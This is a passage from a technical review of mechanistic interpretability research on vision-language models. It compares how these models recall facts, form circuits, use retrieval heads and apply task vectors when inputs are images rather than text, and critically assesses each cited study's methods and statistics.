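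Speech raises the same problem. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that converts audio into discrete tokens. Written prompts produced nearly the same pattern as in the original text model, with strong effects at the subject's name. Spoken prompts produced much weaker and more diffuse effects, though some remained around the subject. So training on speech left the text pathway intact, but a spoken name seemed to engage it only weakly.

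Modica and colleagues can't tell whether the weak traces come from the model or from their set-up. They used synthetic speech, and an automatic transcriber got about 19% of the words wrong. A spoken name also takes up many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single token would probably recover less. SpiritLM has a discrete vocabulary for speech, unlike the continuous vectors that LLaVA's projector produces. If the weak traces do come from the model, representing an input as discrete tokens isn't enough to make it trigger recall as text does.

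### An apparent conflict over early layers in LLaVA

An older result seems to contradict the finding that LLaVA lacks an early site. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) reported that the MLP sublayers in layers 1 to 4 mattered most when LLaVA-7B answered factual questions about pictures, whereas the important ones in its text backbone, Vicuna-7B, were in layers 4 to 7. The paper concluded that multimodal models retrieve facts earlier than text models do.

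The researchers first tried adding noise, but LLaVA's 576 image tokens needed so much of it that restoring individual layers no longer recovered the answer. They then kept the image unchanged and altered the question instead. With a picture of the Space Needle, the original question might be "Which city is this building located in?" The corrupted version replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The researchers copied activations from the original run into the corrupted one, layer by layer, to find which ones made "Seattle" likely again.

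The corrupted question, however, contains a written name, and the early MLP sublayers presumably retrieve facts about the Taj Mahal, as they would for any name. Replacing their output with what they produced for the words "this building" removes those facts, so the probability of "Seattle" could recover even if the early sublayers had never retrieved anything about the Space Needle. Basu and colleagues also found the effect at the words that refer to the picture, while the site missing in LLaVA is at the image tokens, so the two results are compatible.

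Basu and colleagues calculated how much each position contributed to another through attention to see how information moved. The largest contribution from the image to the words "this building" came in the first attention sublayer, mostly from about the last 36 image tokens. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then moved information from those words to the end of the question. These two layers' contributions predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76.

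These measurements show the size of the contributions but not their content. Cross-patching suggests that the information passing from the image to the question in the first layers doesn't determine which entity LLaVA-1.5-7B names, so the early contribution may be something more general. Layers 16 and 17 fit well with the later site that Venhoff and colleagues found.

Basu and colleagues then tested their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, MultEdit, changes the weights of a single early MLP sublayer so that the words referring to the picture lead to a new answer. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, it raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when they rephrased the question. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones. But a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored, as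 Hase and colleagues showed for text models.

If pictures and names lead to the same stored fact, editing the fact through one should also change it for the other. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, edited facts in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B using prompts that combined a picture with text. When they asked about the same entity in text alone, the models often reverted to the old answer. They also found little overlap when they compared individual neurons, and they conclude that the models store an entity's facts in separate pathways for the two modalities.

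I would expect some of this even if the pathways were shared.

An edit tuned on one kind of prompt can fail on another for reasons unrelated to where the fact is stored. Fu and colleagues also scored neurons only by their activity at the last token. The disputed early site is at the entity's token positions, so their results don't show whether images reach it.

### Giving the VLM what the name would have produced

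If the LLaVA models answer wrongly because the early MLP sublayers retrieve nothing from the image, supplying the missing output should improve their answers. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on the three models. For each, they chose 100 questions that its text backbone answered correctly from the name but the VLM answered wrongly from the picture.

They ran the backbone on the written name and saved the output of its MLP sublayers at the name's tokens, over a range of layers. LLaVA's input has no tokens for the name, so they chose where to insert these vectors using a method they called heuristic patching. For each possible starting position in the VLM's input, a gradient calculation estimates how far the inserted vectors would push the VLM's next-token prediction towards the backbone's. If both networks already predict the same token, the calculation instead compares their probabilities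 for the backbone's ten most likely tokens. The researchers then overwrote the VLM's MLP outputs at the highest-scoring position, in all the chosen layers, and checked the answer.

On average, this corrected 35% of the answers. Inserting the same vectors at random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching, which copies LLaVA's own image-token activations from later layers into earlier ones, corrected 13%.

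With 300 questions in total, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 16% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The later layers of these models can evidently use the output of the backbone's MLP sublayers, even though visual training has changed their weights. This supports the claim that the missing output matters.

But this result doesn't show why the output was missing. The inserted vectors would help if the entity's representation formed too late, but they would help just as much if the image tokens had held the identity all along in the wrong form. The backbone computed the vectors from the written name, so they may already contain the facts as well as the entity's identity. They would then also help if there were a shortage of layers, because the facts would arrive early enough for the rest of the network to use them.

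The comparison with random positions is also biased towards the heuristic, which chooses the position that best steers the VLM towards the backbone's prediction. Because the backbone answered every one of these questions correctly, this choice can use information about the correct answer. Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each model and reported the best one, so 35% is probably somewhat too high. Inserting vectors for a different entity, at positions chosen in the same way, would show how much of the improvement depends on the right facts.

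The figure also doesn't mean that patching would close 35% of the recall gap in ordinary use. The test covered only questions the VLM had got wrong, so it couldn't show whether patching would make right answers wrong.

Back-patching did not clearly do better than random insertion, since the standard error of the difference is almost 3 points. The choice of layers weakens this result as evidence against back-patching. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, the researchers copied layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. If entity representations form in the middle-to-late layers, as Venhoff and colleagues believe, many of the copied layers came before those representations had formed. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers copied layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, which skips the early MLP sublayers.

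### Entities that the network can identify early

If recall suffers because the network identifies entities late, or because too few layers are left to retrieve facts, then recall should be better for entities identified early. Cohen and colleagues tested this with the two versions of LLaVA-MORE. They classed an entity as identified early if the model could still name it when they froze the image tokens before layer 5, and late otherwise.

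| Vision encoder | Entities identified | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41.2% |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44.4% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 43.9% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50.3% |

When images replaced names, the models' accuracy dropped more for entities they identified early. Cohen and colleagues conclude that identifying an entity early doesn't help the model use that identity. Accuracy was higher for these entities even when the question named them, so the researchers suggest that the models identify well-known entities sooner.

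Measured by relative loss, however, early identification goes with slightly better recall from pictures. A model that can recall more facts about an entity can also lose more of them. With the CLIP encoder, if the model had lost the same share of its answers for early-identified entities as for late ones, it would have lost 19.6 points, but it lost 18.2. With SigLIP, the expected loss was 21.0 points and the actual loss was 18.3.

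The advantage is small, however, and with only a few hundred entities in each group it could be chance. Both models were also tested on the same pool of entities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results. The two groups may also contain different mixtures of people, landmarks and logos. If having too few layers left were the main problem, identifying an entity ten or more layers sooner should have made a much bigger difference.

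This test has a weakness that affects every explanation based on timing. Freezing shows only that later layers can name the entity from the early image tokens, not that the network had already identified it or that those tokens resemble the representations a name would produce. A mismatch between those two forms would therefore explain the small difference.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

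*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) provides causal evidence about newer and more extensively trained models. The researchers gave VLMs a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then presented the entity by name or as a picture and asked about the same fact. The model could answer from the prompt ("Tokyo") or from its stored knowledge ("France"). The researchers kept only cases in which the model could identify the entity and recall the true fact when nothing contradicted it.

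Models often gave the stored answer more frequently when shown a picture of something than when given its name. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the true artist of an artwork 4.0% of the time when the question named the work and 52.2% when it showed the work. Gemma-3-12B gave the true country of a building 2.2% of the time from its name and 83.0% from its picture. But there was little or no difference for most questions about birth years, and Gemma-3-27B had only small differences on most questions, some of which favored names.

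To find out where the stored answers came from, Paraselli and colleagues disabled MLP sublayers at the entity's positions, five layers at a time. They measured the model's preference between the stored answer y_p and the answer in the prompt y_c:

M = log P(y_p) − log P(y_c)

Disabling these sublayers clearly shifted the preference towards the prompt for pictures, but had much less effect for names. The largest shifts for pictures came from early layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and from layers 9 to 14 in Ministral-3-8B. The Qwen and Gemma results agree with the early site that Venhoff and colleagues found for pictures in those models, and they come from actual interventions instead of gradient estimates.

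These sublayers may still help to recognise the entity rather than retrieve facts about it. A model that can no longer tell what a picture shows has little to go on except the statement in the prompt, so it would switch to the prompt's answer even if these sublayers don't retrieve facts. Paraselli and colleagues checked that the models weren't just drifting towards unrelated answers, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Measuring whether the models could still name the entity after the same intervention would help.

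Their next experiment explains why the intervention had less effect for names. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models moved strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers restored the MLP outputs from the normal run. So the false statement normally seems to suppress what the MLP sublayers retrieve for a name. For pictures, blocking attention to the statement changed little, which suggests the statement hardly suppressed retrieval.

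Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to slow recognition, arguing that the network doesn't link the picture and the statement to the same entity in time. In support, they cite Venhoff and colleagues, who found late recognition in the LLaVA models but describe Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models in these experiments, as forming entity representations immediately. It would also be odd for early MLP sublayers to retrieve facts about an entity that the network hadn't yet recognised.

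A mismatch in form between image tokens and text would resolve this. The MLP sublayers may be able to use the image tokens even if the tokens are too unlike the written name for attention to connect them with the false statement. When image-token activations from the second half of the network were copied into the first layer, the model gave stored answers nearly as rarely as it does with written names. This result is consistent with slow recognition, but equally consistent with a mismatch, because image tokens tend to become more like text in later layers.

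Another experiment by Paraselli and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They replaced the name in the false statement with a picture and described "the entity pictured" as being in Tokyo. When the question included the same picture, all three models gave fewer stored answers, approaching the rate for names. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect. Repeating a picture shouldn't make the network recognise its subject sooner, but it makes the representations in the statement and the question easy to match.

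## How far the circuits for text and image versions of a task overlap

An MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons, so a name and a picture could depend on the same sublayer but on different neurons within it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore compared text and image circuits at the level of individual attention heads and neurons. For each of five tasks, they measured how many components the two circuits shared and tested whether parts of one could replace parts of the other.

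### Five tasks in two versions

Every prompt consisted of some data and a question about it. The data was either text or an image.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects | How many there are of one kind |
| Arithmetic | A calculation with two numbers | The same kind of calculation, in black on a white background | The result |
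| Spatial ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A computer-made scene of four objects | The colour of, say, the third from the left |
| Factual recall | The name of an athlete, musician or landmark | A photograph | The sport, instrument or country |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A generated picture of a scene | Whether it is happy, sad or neutral |

For factual recall, the researchers removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball. They kept only names with a certain number of tokens, so that each position held the same kind of token in every prompt.

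The three models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, all did better on factual recall with text than with images, by 5 points for Qwen, 14 for Gemma and 38 for Pixtral. These differences don't cleanly measure the gap in recall, because the text and image versions covered different sets of entities and the researchers didn't require the models to name the people and landmarks in the photographs. Pixtral did better with images on counting and spatial ordering.

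### Finding a circuit

A component in this study is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. For each prompt p with answer r, the researchers picked a second prompt p′ with a different answer r′. They used the logit difference to measure how strongly the model preferred the right answer:

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

A component is important if LD changes a lot when its activation from p′ replaces its activation from p. The researchers estimated this effect using attribution patching with integrated gradients:

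score(u) = | [a_u(p′) − a_u(p)] × (1/k) Σᵢ ∂LD/∂a_u |

Here a_u is the activation of component u. The sum is over gradients at k = 5 points on a straight line between the input embeddings of the two prompts. Ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at only one point, so it is a cruder approximation.

In factual recall, p and p′ always contained the same question. For example, if p named Dennis Rodman and included a question about which sport he plays, p′ named another athlete and included the same question. A component that responds only to the wording of the question would have almost the same activation in both runs and would score close to zero. Relation heads like those Chughtai and colleagues found should therefore add little to the overlap between the two circuits.

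The researchers ranked the components by average score and kept the top few percent as a candidate circuit. To test it, they ran the model on p but replaced the activations of all other components with those from p′. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (LD_circuit − LD_ablated) / (LD_full − LD_ablated)

LD_full is the logit difference in the intact model, and LD_ablated is the difference after replacing every component's activation. For example, if the logit difference is 10 in the intact model, −8 with everything replaced and 7 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 15/18, or 83%. For each task and modality, the researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

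The circuit sizes they list average about 5% of the model's components for text and 13% for images, although they state the averages as 7% and 15%. They attribute the larger image circuits to images having more tokens.

### Measuring the overlap

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts by token position. The data positions hold the image or text that the question is about, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces the answer.

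They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they also computed the IoU of random circuits of the same sizes and used it to normalise the result:

NIoU = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

For example, if the raw overlap is 0.20 and the random baseline is 0.09, the score is (0.20 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.12. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. The researchers calculated the IoU separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because neurons far outnumber heads.

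Normalised overlap between the text and image circuits was close to zero at the data positions in all tasks and models. It averaged 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. Even Gemma, whose language model was trained on images and text together, had largely separate circuits for the two.

These scores are hard to judge because IoU is low whenever two circuits differ greatly in size. Gemma's circuits for factual recall contain 5% of its components for text and 20% for images. If the query parts differed in the same proportion, their IoU could be at most 0.25 (about 0.22 after normalisation), even if the image circuit contained every component of the text circuit. The query parts may well be closer in size than that, since the question has about the same number of tokens in both versions, but the 12% should probably still not be judged against a maximum of 100%.

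The score at the data positions has another problem. Words can't be matched to particular image patches, so the researchers ignored position there and compared only which heads and neurons each circuit used. An image covers many positions, and its circuit could include a large share of the model's neurons at one position or another. If it included all of them, any text circuit would lie entirely within it, but so would any random circuit, and the normalised score would be zero regardless of which neurons the text circuit used. How close the real circuits come to this extreme depends on how often the same neurons recur across image tokens.

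### Swapping parts between circuits

To test whether different components perform the same function, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the two circuits. For example, they ran the text version of a task with the data and generation parts of the text circuit but the query part of the image circuit. At the question's tokens, this kept the components that matter for images active and ablated those that matter only for text. The swap changed only which components could respond normally to the prompt, and did not move activations from an image run to a text run.

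The researchers swapped parts of the circuits between the text and image versions of each task, in both directions, and averaged the results. They rescaled faithfulness so that 0 corresponded to swapping in an equal number of random components and 1 to the original circuit. Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the random baseline in every task.

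Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work at the query and generation positions, which implies some redundancy in the network. But a swap leaves the shared components in place, and these may account for most of the circuits' performance. If so, the other components could differ between the circuits simply because they contribute little. Keeping only the shared components and measuring faithfulness again would help to distinguish these explanations.

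In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on text-only models. Their main task was to copy from earlier in the prompt, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found for one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

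Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can change which ones the discovery method selects. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, since they did find a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model handles text and images differently, and the swap test deserves more weight. However, the Pythia circuits don't distinguish between token positions, while the main contrast in VLMs is between positions.

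### What the failed data swap means

Nikankin and colleagues also conclude that models are less accurate on images mainly because they process image and text data differently, but the swap test doesn't establish this. Pixtral counted objects correctly 66.1% of the time from images and 49.3% from text, even though its data components overlapped as little on this task as on the others. A model can evidently do well with images despite having separate data components for them.

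For factual recall, the data swap could also fail because the two circuits identify the subject differently. The image circuit has to recognise Dennis Rodman in a photograph, while the text circuit has to combine the tokens of his name. Neither circuit is likely to contain the components the other needs for this first step. That alone could make the swap fail, even if both circuits used the same neurons to retrieve the fact that Rodman played basketball. The failure shows that the data parts as a whole aren't interchangeable, but it can't show at which step they differ.

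### Whether noise lowers the measured overlap

Circuit discovery can give different results even when the task and modality stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three text tasks many times and searched for the circuit each time. They used the same family of methods as Nikankin and colleagues, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two circuits for the same task in the same model had an IoU of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

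If the VLM circuits are this unstable, an overlap of 38% at the generation position could reflect substantial real sharing. Instability is a harder explanation to accept for the 12% at the query positions, and harder still for the near-zero score at the data positions, unless the noise is much worse there. But the comparison is rough, because Méloux and colleagues studied circuits made of connections, some with fewer than ten, so changing one or two could alter the IoU considerably. A better control would be to split the text prompts for one task in half, find a circuit from each half, and treat the overlap between them as the most one could expect between text and images.

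A more stable discovery method would solve only part of the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents one that is at least as consistent as the usual method when researchers resample the prompts, but the paper reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits. Small differences in wording between the text and image prompts could therefore lower the overlap for reasons unrelated to vision.

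Matching components by position could also lower the score at the query positions, because a component counts as shared only if it matters at the same word. Suppose one head collects information about Rodman at the word "athlete" when the prompt names him, and at "play" when it shows his photograph. The measure would count that head as two different components. This can't happen at the generation position, which is a single token, so it may explain part of the difference between 12% and 38%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the swapped query parts kept their positions and still worked.

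### Shared sublayers, separate neurons

For Gemma-3-12B, these results seem to conflict with those of Venhoff and colleagues, who found that factual recall depended on the same two groups of sublayers whether the entity was named or pictured. One group was in the early layers at the entity's positions, where Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap.

The two studies measured overlap at different levels of detail. Suppose an early MLP sublayer has 10,000 neurons, and a name depends on 300 of them while a picture depends on a different 300. The two circuits would match perfectly when compared by sublayer but have no overlap when compared by neuron. The results differ less at the last position, since the overlap measured by heads and neurons there is 38%.

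The studies also corrupted the input differently. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or picture, which can remove even the information that the input refers to an athlete. Nikankin and colleagues substituted another entity of the same kind, so their scores mainly reflect what distinguishes one athlete from another. Some of the sublayers that matter for both names and pictures may therefore do fairly general processing.

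Whether Gemma "reuses" its text mechanism for images depends on the level of analysis. The sublayer result supports the claim that images engage the same stage of the network as names. The lack of overlap between neurons is evidence against the stronger claim that a photograph of Rodman activates the same stored association as his name, but it doesn't refute that claim, because different neurons can add similar vectors to the residual stream. A more direct test would compare what an early MLP sublayer outputs for the name and for the photograph.

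### Heads that find the evidence

Studies of attention heads alone find much more sharing. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the part of a long input that contains the answer. They scored each head by the attention from the question's tokens to the relevant text or image, minus the attention when the question was "N/A". They compared the top 5% of heads for text with the top 5% for images in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families.

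On average, 51% of the top heads were the same, with a range of 18% to 64% across models and input lengths. Random selections would share about 5%. An overlap of 51% is equivalent to a normalised IoU of about 0.32, nearly three times the average of 0.12 that Nikankin and colleagues found at the query positions, where these heads also operate. The difference is probably partly because their average includes neurons and counts a component as shared only if it matters at the same word.

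The 51% overlap also makes modality seem to matter more than it does, because the text and image evidence differed in other ways. The text evidence was a sentence stating a fact, while the image evidence was a picture that the model had to match with one of several options. When Li and colleagues turned the sentences into images of written text, the overlap with the heads for ordinary text rose to 79%.

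Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, found something similar in eight models that also accept audio. They inserted a six-digit number into a long video, either as speech or as a banner on the screen. Depending on the model, 69% to 83% of the top heads were the same for both. The overlap was smaller between spoken digits and natural images. Which heads a model uses therefore seems to depend more on what it has to find than on the modality.

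In the arithmetic task of Nikankin and colleagues, the image also contained written characters, but the data components barely overlapped with those for text. The two results are consistent if the model uses separate components to read the characters and many of the same heads to pass the information on to the question.

Both groups tested whether the heads matter by disabling them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Li and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads found with text and image tasks, and the model's score on questions about long documents fell from 48.2% to 5.7%. Disabling random heads lowered it to 32.2%. The larger drop confirms that retrieval heads are important, but the disabled heads included some specific to one modality.

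Wang and colleagues selected the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed digits, and found 14 such shared heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Disabling them lowered accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, by 22.3 percentage points more than disabling random heads in the same layers. Disabling 14 heads selected for their ability to find natural images lowered it by only 2.5 points more than disabling random heads. Across two models and eight benchmarks, disabling the shared heads did more damage in 15 of 16 comparisons. A few heads used for both speech and on-screen text are therefore important for a range of visual tasks.

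In the tests used to find these heads, the model only had to locate an answer in the input, whereas factual recall requires information that the input doesn't contain. Shared heads could carry an entity's identity from a picture to the question without helping the model retrieve facts about it. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that heads associated with recalling knowledge from language attend mostly to text tokens, though some other heads respond to both text and images. That suggests less sharing in recall than in retrieval from the input, but attention patterns alone can't show whether the knowledge heads would help the model recall facts about something shown in a picture.

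Neurons and heads may also be the wrong units for this comparison, since one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Some researchers instead use sparse features, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that images and text about the same concept activate some of the same features, but this evidence is only qualitative. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP sublayer using sparse features, and traces how those features contribute to the output of Gemma-3-4B. Researchers could test whether separate neurons in the early layers retrieve the same facts by applying this method to matching names and photographs, then disabling the features that both activate.

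## Task vectors made from text and applied to images

The text and image circuits for a task overlap most at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A task vector, the activation that encodes the task defined by a set of examples, forms at the same position. If a vector made from written examples also works when the query is an image, the later layers must be able to apply a task learned from text to what the image shows.

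Luo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, which are adapter-based models with 32 layers, and in Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model with 36.

### From written capitals to a flag

The experiment is the usual test for a task vector, with a picture in place of the written query. For the capitals task, the first prompt lists five countries and their capitals in words, with a colon before each answer, and ends with a sixth country and a colon. The researchers save the activation at that final colon at some layer l. They then insert it at layer l and the final colon of a prompt that contains only a flag, with no examples or instruction:

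y = f_patch(x_image | h_text)

If the flag is Egypt's, the model should answer "Cairo", though only the first token has to match.

The patch replaces the whole activation, including anything the final position had already collected about the flag, so the model has to read the country's identity from the image tokens in the layers above l. Salazar and colleagues similarly found that the final position reads an object's identity directly from the image in the later layers.

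Luo and colleagues built six tasks of this kind, each with 30 validation items and 100 test items. The layer that worked best on the validation items was near the middle of the two adapter-based models and somewhat later in Mantis-Fuyu. The table shows the results for Idefics2. The baseline always gives the most common answer among the examples.

| Task | Example | Baseline | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt |
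|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Greece: Athens | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Currency | Italy: Euro | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Latin name | Gray wolf: Canis lupus | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Young | Common dolphin: calf | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Colour | Persimmon: orange | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Flavour | Strawberry: sweet | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Without a vector or examples, Idefics2 scored 0.01 on average. The capitals task is the clearest evidence that transfer works, because the model can't score well by repeating a common answer. The Latin names task is nearly as good evidence, but only the first token was scored, so the model may have produced only the beginning of the genus. The flavour task is the weakest evidence, because always giving the most common answer would score almost as well.

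### Patching compared with prompting

The researchers also put the written examples directly in the prompt, before the picture. This worked much less well than using a single vector, even though it gave the model all the information in the examples.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
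| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

With text examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated part of the input. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.14. The wording of the template doesn't explain the failure, because Idefics2 did no better with text examples in the format it was trained on (0.15, compared with 0.54 for patching).

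The vector may work better than the examples it summarises because it comes from a run in which the query was also text. When a prompt mixes text examples with a picture query, the model has to form its summary after the input has switched from words to a picture, and this step may fail. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector contains more useful information than the examples. Patching the activation from the mixed prompt into a run with only a picture would test whether the summary had formed in the mixed prompt.

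LLaVA-1.5 benefits less consistently than its average suggests. Its scores on the young of animals (0.18) and on flavours (0.31) matched the baseline's, and it did slightly better on both tasks with the examples in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from image examples, so Luo and colleagues didn't test it with them.

In Idefics2, text vectors beat image examples in the prompt by an average of 8 points. This lead comes entirely from one task, the young of animals. Without it, the averages are about 0.48 for text vectors and 0.49 for image examples. The Idefics2 results therefore support the claim that text vectors are a workable substitute for image examples, but not that they are generally better. In Mantis-Fuyu, text vectors did at least as well as image examples on every task, though the model's accuracy was low throughout.

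### Separating the task from the query

Luo and colleagues also tested every combination of text and image for the examples and the query. The test items are the same in both modalities, so the results help to show where accuracy is lost. These are the scores for Idefics2:

| Source of the vector | Six tasks, written query | Six tasks, image query | Capitals, written query | Capitals, image query |
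|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Image examples | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

For capitals, switching from names to flags lowers the score much more when it is done in the query than in the examples. Changing the query from a name to a flag lowers the score by 36 points with a text vector and 23 with an image vector. Changing the examples from names to flags lowers it by 16 points for written queries and 3 for flag queries. LLaVA-1.5's score drops even more when the query changes, from 0.97 for names to 0.31 for flags.

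LLaVA-1.5 has evidently learned nearly all these capitals and can use the vector, but it often can't give the capital when shown the flag. This resembles the recall gap, with the important difference that nobody checked whether the model could name the countries from their flags. Some of the loss probably occurs because the model doesn't recognize the flag.

Over the six tasks combined, Idefics2's score falls more when the examples are changed from text to images than when the query is. The task of naming an animal's young again accounts for much of this difference. A vector made from image examples scored only 0.04 on this task even when the query was the animal's written name, so the low score can't be due to trouble recognising the query. Without this task, the two changes lower the score by about the same amount.

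Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model must first recognise what each picture shows. If so, image examples should do better when the model has to recognise something from text instead. In a few trials, they used written descriptions as queries, such as one of a pink starfish in green and purple pants (Patrick Star). Vectors from image examples led to the right answers where prompts containing text or image examples often failed. However, these are selected cases, with no accuracy figures.

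### Ordinary questions about photographs

The six tasks are rather artificial, so Luo and colleagues made three more from VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. The questions asked what kind of food a picture showed, what colour a man's shirt was and what a man was holding. The model was not given the question and had to infer the task from examples, each of which paired an answer with either a picture or a long written description of the picture.

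Patching the text vector into Idefics2 gave an average accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for prompting with the text examples and 0.52 for prompting with image examples. The lead over text prompting was only 6 points, compared with 33 on the original tasks. With 100 test pictures per task, a lead that small could be due to chance.

Text prompting may have done so much better here because its usual failure is to just name what is in the image. That gives the wrong answer when the task is to name a capital, but often the right one when the task is to identify the kind of food in a picture. The tasks here also don't require facts from outside the image, so they are a weak test of recall.

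### How the vector forms

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to Idefics2, without patching, to see what the final colon encodes at each layer when the model processes text or image examples. In the capitals task, the early layers mostly decoded to "auf", a token the lens returns for colons in this model. The middle layers decoded to words such as "headquarters", and the last layers decoded to city names such as "Rome".

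The researchers call these the input, task and answer phases. They cover roughly the first 50% of the layers, the next 40% and the last 10%, whether the examples are text or images. In a 32-layer model, the word for the task would therefore appear at about layer 17 and the answer at about layer 29.

These boundaries are inexact because the researchers drew the curves by comparing only three tokens: "auf", one word they had chosen for the task, and the correct answer. The curves show which of the three was most likely at each layer, but all three could be unlikely compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

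The lens readings at layer 18 show more clearly what text and image vectors share. The top word for both vectors was "currency" for currencies and "species" for Latin names. But for flavours, the text vector decoded to "flavor" and "taste", while the image vector decoded to "yes", "none" and "anger". For the young of animals, the text vector decoded to "pup" and "babies", and the image vector to "young" and "teenager". The image examples seem to have conveyed the general topic without making clear which kind of word the answer should be, which may be why the image vector worked so badly.

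Some vectors decode to possible answers instead of a description of the task. The text vector for food colours gave "yellow", "pink" and "green". These vectors resemble the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in text models, which promote a whole class of answers regardless of the subject. A vector that only promoted colour words could raise accuracy a little. But promoting capitals in general couldn't produce the right one for 61% of flags, so at least for capitals the model must combine the vector with information from the picture.

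Luo and colleagues also plotted activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. At layer 23, the activations at the final colon mostly clustered by task, with text and image examples mixed together, though the two food tasks overlapped. At the same layer, the activations for the example inputs (the country names and flags) clustered by modality. The network therefore seems to form similar summaries of the task while still representing the text and image examples differently. The plot doesn't show how similar the summaries are, because distances in a t-SNE plot can be misleading.

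### Learning a task from pictures

A model may form similar summaries of a task from text and images but still learn the task better from one than the other. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, compared the two using a task in which one object in a group differs from the rest in either colour or shape. The model had to infer from the examples which property mattered, then name the odd one's colour or shape in a new group. The group was either a picture or a sentence describing the same objects.

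Without examples, the models scored 39% to 50% in both versions, as expected if they could read the groups but had to guess which property to report. With four examples, scores clearly differed between the two versions.

| Model | Four text examples | Four image examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.7% | 78.8% |

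The gap is smaller in the larger models. With images, the models more often reported the wrong property, but they also made more mistakes after choosing the right one, so failure to infer the task explains only part of the gap.

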